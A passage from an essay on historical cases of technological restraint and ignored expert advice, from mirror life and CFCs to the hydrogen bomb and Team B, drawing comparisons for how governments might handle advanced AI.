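These conclusions came from a 300-page technical report, but nobody has a mirror bacterium to test them on. The scientists who wrote it said "could" and "plausible" rather than giving a probability, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. In 1974, scientists had agreed to wait until they could assess the risk or contain it. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers who backed the mirror life warning in February 2025 said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks.

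The analysis changed the minds of people who had wanted to build mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of the analysis's authors had received a $3 million grant, awarded in 2019, to design and construct mirror cells. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life, turned against it. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no research group was known to be trying to create it. An AI safety researcher would hope for a similar response from AI developers who consulted a good adviser.

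Several US funders have said they won't pay for research that aims to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel discussion where an adviser to the organisation said that options for governing the field were still under negotiation, and argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. For now, restraint depends mostly on scientists and their funders.

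Holding back has been easy so far because few people were trying to build mirror life and none was close to succeeding. In November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues at RAND still thought it might be 10 to 30 years away (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026). Scientists can also get the most useful products without mirror life. Mirror-image proteins may make good drugs because they last longer in the body, and chemists can make them one molecule at a time. United Nations University reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board considers the risks of such molecules low.

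Harder choices may come later. Ireland says the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group set up to discuss the danger, has warned that advances in mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells could be combined to build a mirror cell. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions mirror genomes as one possible key step. If scientists have to stop before that step, some will have to give up research they consider useful and safe. Similarly, an AI company might agree never to build a dangerous superintelligence but object to stopping two generations earlier.

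### Biological weapons

In May 1969, President Nixon's administration began a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. By then the army had spent more than 25 years developing biological weapons, and its field tests suggested the weapons could infect people over a large area. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence services took part in the review, and outside scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also sent advice.

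Critics of biological weapons argued that germs act too slowly to be useful in battle, depend on the weather and might spread to friendly troops or civilians, though they didn't claim that the weapons would never work. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so biological weapons added little. Perfecting them might also show poorer countries how to kill on the same scale cheaply. The heads of the armed forces wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, did not support their position.

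On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited research to defence. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He extended the decision to toxins three months later, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The decision still stands, but a Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity warns that genetic differences might one day let an attacker target some people and spare others, which would undermine one of Nixon's arguments for it.

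Politics helped too. Protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and Congress had started asking questions. Nixon could answer some of this criticism by giving up weapons that his generals had little use for. He kept the right to retaliate with lethal chemical weapons, and his decision did not restrict tear gas or herbicides.

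The Soviet Union did not follow his example. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

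Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a current programme. The United States had sincerely decided to stop, but the other side remained unconvinced for 22 years. The United States could accept that because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that gave up advanced AI while a rival secretly continued might have no comparable deterrent.

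### Nuclear tests

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. People around the world began to demand an end to nuclear tests. President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to stop testing. Some, such as the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Soviet Union would cheat and get ahead.

In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could test a nuclear bomb without being caught. They agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land, with some ships and aircraft, would have a good chance of detecting explosions of 1 to 5 kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. They were less confident about detecting underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Even with all the stations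 in place, they expected that inspectors would have to visit the sites of 20 to 100 earthquakes a year because the signals could have come from a bomb of 5 kilotons or more.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. They had no treaty and never built the stations, but the pause lasted almost three years. France, which had not promised to hold back, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

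The experts' estimate had begun to look wrong much sooner. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than they had expected, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavern could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Digging the cavern would have been an enormous job, but opponents of a ban now had a scientific argument. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were producing new evidence to get out of a deal.

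A shared AI risk assessment could have the same problem. If American and Chinese advisers agreed that the next generation of models was safe to build under certain limits, new test results might overturn that finding within months. Each government would then have to judge whether the other had changed its position because of the evidence or for political reasons. They could reduce suspicion by agreeing beforehand on how to revise the assessment.

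Negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made their leaders more eager for an agreement.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did much less to slow the development of weapons. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The scientific analysis most influenced what the treaty covered, because governments banned only the tests that they could detect.

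### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to it unchanged. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

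Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers called the idea that CFCs damage the ozone layer speculative, and nobody had yet measured any damage. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the idea in 1976, and two years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where companies could easily replace them with other gases or pumps. But the academy's estimates of eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 per cent in 1976 to over 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984. A government that had waited for the experts to settle on a number would have had little reason to act in 1984.

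In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs had caused the loss. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries ten more years.

The protocol also required experts to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. As the evidence became stronger, governments tightened the limits, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and in 1992 to end it in rich countries by 1996. They have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol covers, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066.

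Substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but gave up around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. CFCs accounted for only a few per cent of its sales, and it hoped to sell the replacements. In March 1988, days after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs altogether.

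Countries also had unusually good incentives to cut CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would benefit Americans far more than it cost them even if no other country joined in, so the United States had no reason to wait for others. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose trade in CFCs with its members, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and every country eventually joined.

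Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. No comparable instrument could detect a secret AI project from the other side of the world.

### How AI compares

| Case | Evidence of danger | Value people gave up | Substitutes | How easily others could check | Who had to hold back |
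|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Plausible, but no known harm | Some research, for a few months to a few years | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Fairly easily, through funders and colleagues | A small scientific field |
| Mirror life | Mostly theory | Little so far | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Hard if a project is secret | A few research groups |
| Biological weapons | Field tests of the weapons | Little for a nuclear power | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Very hard | One state at first, then all |
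| Nuclear tests above ground | Measured fallout | Little, because tests continued underground | Underground tests | Easily, from a distance | Three states at first |
| CFCs | Theory, then measurements | A modest part of the chemical industry | New chemicals within a few years | Fairly easily, from the air | A few large producers, then all states |
| Advanced AI | Forecasts and some accidents | Possibly enormous wealth and military power | Weaker or specialised AI, for some uses | Large data centres are visible, but algorithms aren't | A few companies and two leading states, perhaps more later |

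The evidence about AI is most like what biologists had in 1974 and 2024, when experts also warned about something that had never happened. However, AI agents have already caused real accidents, which recombinant DNA had not. The biologists' example suggests that people can act on such evidence, although both groups had little to lose. Governments gave up CFCs completely only after measuring the damage, and with AI the first clear measurement of harm might come too late.

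The number of actors is also fairly encouraging because, as with nuclear tests, a few organisations are far ahead of everyone else, and most of them are in two countries. That could change if better algorithms make powerful AI cheaper to build. Checking on rivals would probably be harder than with nuclear tests in the atmosphere but easier than with biological weapons, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

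AI differs most in what people would have to give up. DuPont could drop CFCs and remain a large chemical company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little else to sell besides AI. Specialised systems could provide some of the benefits, since an AI that designs drugs doesn't need to be able to run a company. But nothing else offers a government the military advantage it might expect from superintelligence.

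These five cases can't show how often expert warnings work, because all of them ended in at least some restraint. AI Impacts gives a longer list of valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. The list shows that restraint isn't rare, but it has the same limitation.

Such a selection can be misleading. Suppose experts have warned about 100 technologies, and people held back 10 of them. If famous scientists supported the warning in all 10 cases, their support might look decisive. But if they also supported 70 of the 90 warnings that people ignored, then people held back in only 10 of the 80 cases where famous scientists supported the warning. In a real case from 1949, famous scientists advised the United States against developing the hydrogen bomb, and it developed the bomb anyway.

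Comparing decisions within a single case avoids part of this problem. Nixon's review covered chemical and biological weapons, and he gave up only the biological ones, which his generals valued less. The 1963 test ban covered only the nuclear tests that its negotiators could monitor. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans nine years before it agreed to limit them in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace. In each case, the government had much the same scientific advice about both parts of the decision, so the advice alone can't explain why it treated them differently.

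If leaders treat AI the same way, they will first accept limits on uses they don't much need, such as chatbots that help people make biological weapons. Recursive self-improvement worries safety researchers most, but leaders would probably keep it for as long as they could because it promises the largest lead over their rivals.

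## When was expert analysis ignored, or used to go faster?

Scientists who feared atomic bombs helped start the programmes that built them, because in warning governments they also revealed that such bombs were possible. In 1949 the US government's leading nuclear scientists advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman went ahead anyway. American analysts later exaggerated Soviet missile forces, and the United States kept building missiles after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet force was smaller than claimed. Better AI analysis might have corrected some of these mistakes, but in 1949 it would also have confirmed that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb.

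### The atomic warnings of 1939 and 1940

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that research on uranium might lead to powerful bombs. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it, according to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted the letter, and an adviser delivered it to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt set up a committee and provided $6,000 for research, but the full-scale effort began only two years later.

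By then, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had made the bomb look much more practical. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*, most experts had assumed that a chain reaction would need tons of uranium, which nobody had. Frisch and Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 they would need, a rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told British officials that about a pound would be enough, and that a bomb could be as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite.

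Frisch and Peierls recommended building an atomic bomb, even though they expected it to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They had no evidence that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but physicists had already published the theory, so a German project was quite conceivable. They thought that no shelter would protect people and that the best defence was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain couldn't wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb.

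Their estimate of a pound was far too low. A plain sphere of uranium-235 needs to weigh about 50 kilograms, more than 100 times as much. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* nonetheless judges the analysis fundamentally sound. Despite the error, the memorandum helped launch Britain's atomic project and the Manhattan Project, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*.

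Frisch and Peierls knew their finding was dangerous in itself, so they asked officials to keep it secret. Even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. But Soviet spies in Britain soon learned about the British work. Their reports, along with intelligence about a German project, led Stalin to consider resuming nuclear research in 1942, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. He decided to go ahead even though German troops were advancing into his country.

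The German project was far behind. In 1942 German officials decided not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), and an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg in late 1944 that supported this conclusion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail.

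### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

American scientists had studied the hydrogen bomb since 1942 without finding a design that would work. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. All eight who attended the meeting advised against such an effort.

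The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave several technical reasons, including that scientists could find out whether a design worked only by building and exploding it, and might need many tests. The committee thought an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but it couldn't tell whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy a larger area per dollar than existing bombs. Six members added that if the Soviet Union ever used hydrogen bombs, the United States could reply with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs.

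The moral objection was that the bomb's power had no limit. Its fuel was cheap, so engineers could make it as big as a plane or ship could carry. The same six members wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They hoped American restraint would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

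In the same report, the committee recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and considered ways to produce more bomb material, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general.

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed on the technical facts but not on what to do about the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman they agreed that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time, and that by 1956 it might not add much to America's power to retaliate. Lilienthal, the chairman, and two other commissioners opposed developing it for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to try secret talks with the Soviet Union first, and to build the bomb if the talks failed and the military agreed.

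In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that Soviet leaders wouldn't believe an American promise to hold back. They might also see a reversal during a crisis as a sign that the United States was about to attack. A country that paused AI development could face the same problem when it resumed.

The scientists had stressed the hydrogen bomb's power to show how terrible it was, but Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, used that power as a reason to build it. He thought the case against the bomb contradicted itself. He asked Truman why it should be singled out if it could do no more than existing weapons, and argued that if it was far more destructive, it could decide a war. By his figures, a hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal about 143 atomic bombs.

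### Why Truman went ahead

Fear that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb mattered most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. McMahon pointed out that the first Soviet atomic bomb had come three years earlier than intelligence services had recently expected.

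Most atomic scientists had made a better estimate. At the end of the Second World War they predicted that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and its first test came four years and six weeks after America's. The physicist Herbert York recounts this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He adds that many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and were shocked by the test.

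Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him on the hydrogen bomb, but he had already made up his mind by the time they reported on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. Truman (1950), *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced that work on the weapon would "continue".

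Better intelligence would have confirmed part of his fear, because Soviet scientists had been studying the problem since 1946. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet officials discussed how to advance the work less than four days after Truman's directive, and that the government ordered a development programme on 26 February.

But Truman had more time than his advisers feared. The United States tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first comparable design three years later. York considered what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had kept to the same schedule. He concluded that the United States would have started a crash programme after a smaller Soviet test in 1953 and caught up by April 1956 at the latest. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because turning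 a test device into a large stock of weapons takes years.

American tests also helped the Soviet programme. In early 1954 Soviet scientists were stuck and had serious doubts about their latest design. Then they learned of a huge American test in March. The United States had told them nothing about how its bomb worked, but the test convinced them that an effective design existed and could not be either of the types they had been working on. This redirected their search, and Goncharov reports that they found the key idea within weeks.

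Feasibility affected the American advisers' views too. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a hydrogen bomb design that could work. Oppenheimer later called such ideas "technically sweet" and said that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew in 1951.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon be far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Flights by U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt it, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union and he kept them secret. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

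American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. As they covered more of the Soviet Union, the official estimates fell.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |

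The Soviet Union probably had about four intercontinental missile launchers in 1961, not counting those at its test site. The 1960 estimates also matched the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's new land-based missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

By October 1961 the Kennedy administration was saying publicly that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, along with 54 larger land-based missiles and 656 on submarines. Kennedy had already sped up the missile programmes before estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell sharply, and the Air Force wanted several thousand Minutemen. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, reportedly told Kennedy that about 1,000 was the smallest number they could propose to Congress without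 a political disaster.

McNamara gave another reason in 1967, saying that the United States had built more missiles than it needed because in 1961 it could not be sure how many the Soviet Union would build. Satellite photographs showed how many launchers existed but not what the Soviet Union planned. The Soviet Union went on to build more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles during the 1960s. McNamara thought that each side had been reacting to the other, so the American build-up may have helped cause the Soviet one it was meant to guard against.

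### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics accused the CIA of the opposite mistake, because it had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the late 1960s. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the agency's evidence and write their own assessments. The most famous panel assessed Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B. The historian Richard Pipes led it, and the organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

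Team B argued that CIA analysts paid too much attention to counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It read Soviet military writings as evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and it interpreted uncertain evidence accordingly. For example, when it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it found the absence hard to explain and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one secretly. By that reasoning, even a lack of evidence for the system could not have reassured Team B.

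The CIA's own estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones, and Team B's conclusions soon reached the press. Several members campaigned for higher military spending, and some later joined the Reagan administration, which greatly increased it.

Some of Team B's claims could later be checked. It expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, the year of the exercise. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had some basis for its concerns, because the Soviet military did plan for nuclear war, but such planning doesn't show that Soviet leaders expected to win one.

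### Which mistakes could AI analysis prevent?

AI analysis would be least likely to help where the main problem was the spread of news that a technology was feasible, and it could make that problem worse. Frisch and Peierls couldn't explain why a German bomb was a danger without explaining how to make one. Someone who asks an AI adviser whether a new training method could produce a dangerous superintelligence may likewise learn that the method works. Rivals may then respond to the capability and ignore the warning, as formal models of races also suggest. Developers could restrict such findings to people who need them to reduce the danger, but restrictions can fail, as they did when atomic secrets reached Moscow despite strict wartime security.

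AI could do more to correct exaggerated fears of rivals. Satellite photographs reduced the estimate of Soviet missiles from hundreds to a handful, and AI tools that analyse public information might similarly correct estimates of foreign AI projects. But a more accurate estimate won't always change the decision. Suppose a leader thinks it would be 20 times as bad to lack a weapon that a rival has as to build one unnecessarily. If building the weapon would prevent that loss, the leader should build it unless the chance that the rival is building one is below 5 per cent. An adviser that lowered the leader's estimate from 90 to 30 per cent would not change the decision.

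Information about the danger of the programme itself could matter more. If the adviser showed that an unnecessary programme was ten times as harmful as the leader had thought, the leader should go ahead only if the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to be building the weapon. AI advisers have an argument here that opponents of the hydrogen bomb lacked, because building a misaligned superintelligence could be a disaster for the country that built it, whereas testing a hydrogen bomb did not risk losing control of the bomb.

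Even so, the analysis has to arrive before the programme has too much support. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that officials preparing the 1950 decision asked whether a programme to test the hydrogen bomb's feasibility would prejudge the decision to build it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, saw that success would quickly lead to production. In early 1952 the scientist Vannevar Bush urged him to delay the first test, so that the United States and the Soviet Union could try to agree on a ban before anyone knew the bomb worked. By then Acheson thought nothing could stop the programme. In 1949, when fewer people had committed themselves, an AI adviser could have produced Bush's argument in an afternoon, and it would have had much more effect than in 1952.

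Leaders could still choose the advice they preferred. To get a more alarming assessment, Bush's CIA had to recruit a panel, Team B, and give it access to secrets, whereas an official could get one from an AI system by rewording the question. Public records of forecasts would help to show which advisers deserved attention. In 1949, such a record would have favoured the atomic scientists over the intelligence services on the timing of Soviet bombs. But Team B's forecast about bombers took more than seven years to be proved wrong, and its claims about Soviet intentions could never be clearly scored.

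AI might be most useful for finding options that people have overlooked. Truman considered either building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally, and Bundy thought he made the right choice between the two. Nobody studied a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban hydrogen bomb tests, although Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing one. Like the 1963 test ban treaty, the agreement would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, and both sides could have continued theoretical work. If the Soviet Union had broken it, the United States would have had warning and time to respond.

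Bundy blamed the omission on secrecy, narrow staff work and personal feuds. Even George Kennan, who advised Acheson on the subject, didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had. An AI adviser would have had no career or standing with Strauss to protect, but it would have needed access to the same secrets. Truman would also have had to ask for more options, and Stalin would have had to accept the ban. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later doubted that Stalin would have accepted it. He thought Stalin would have treated any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.
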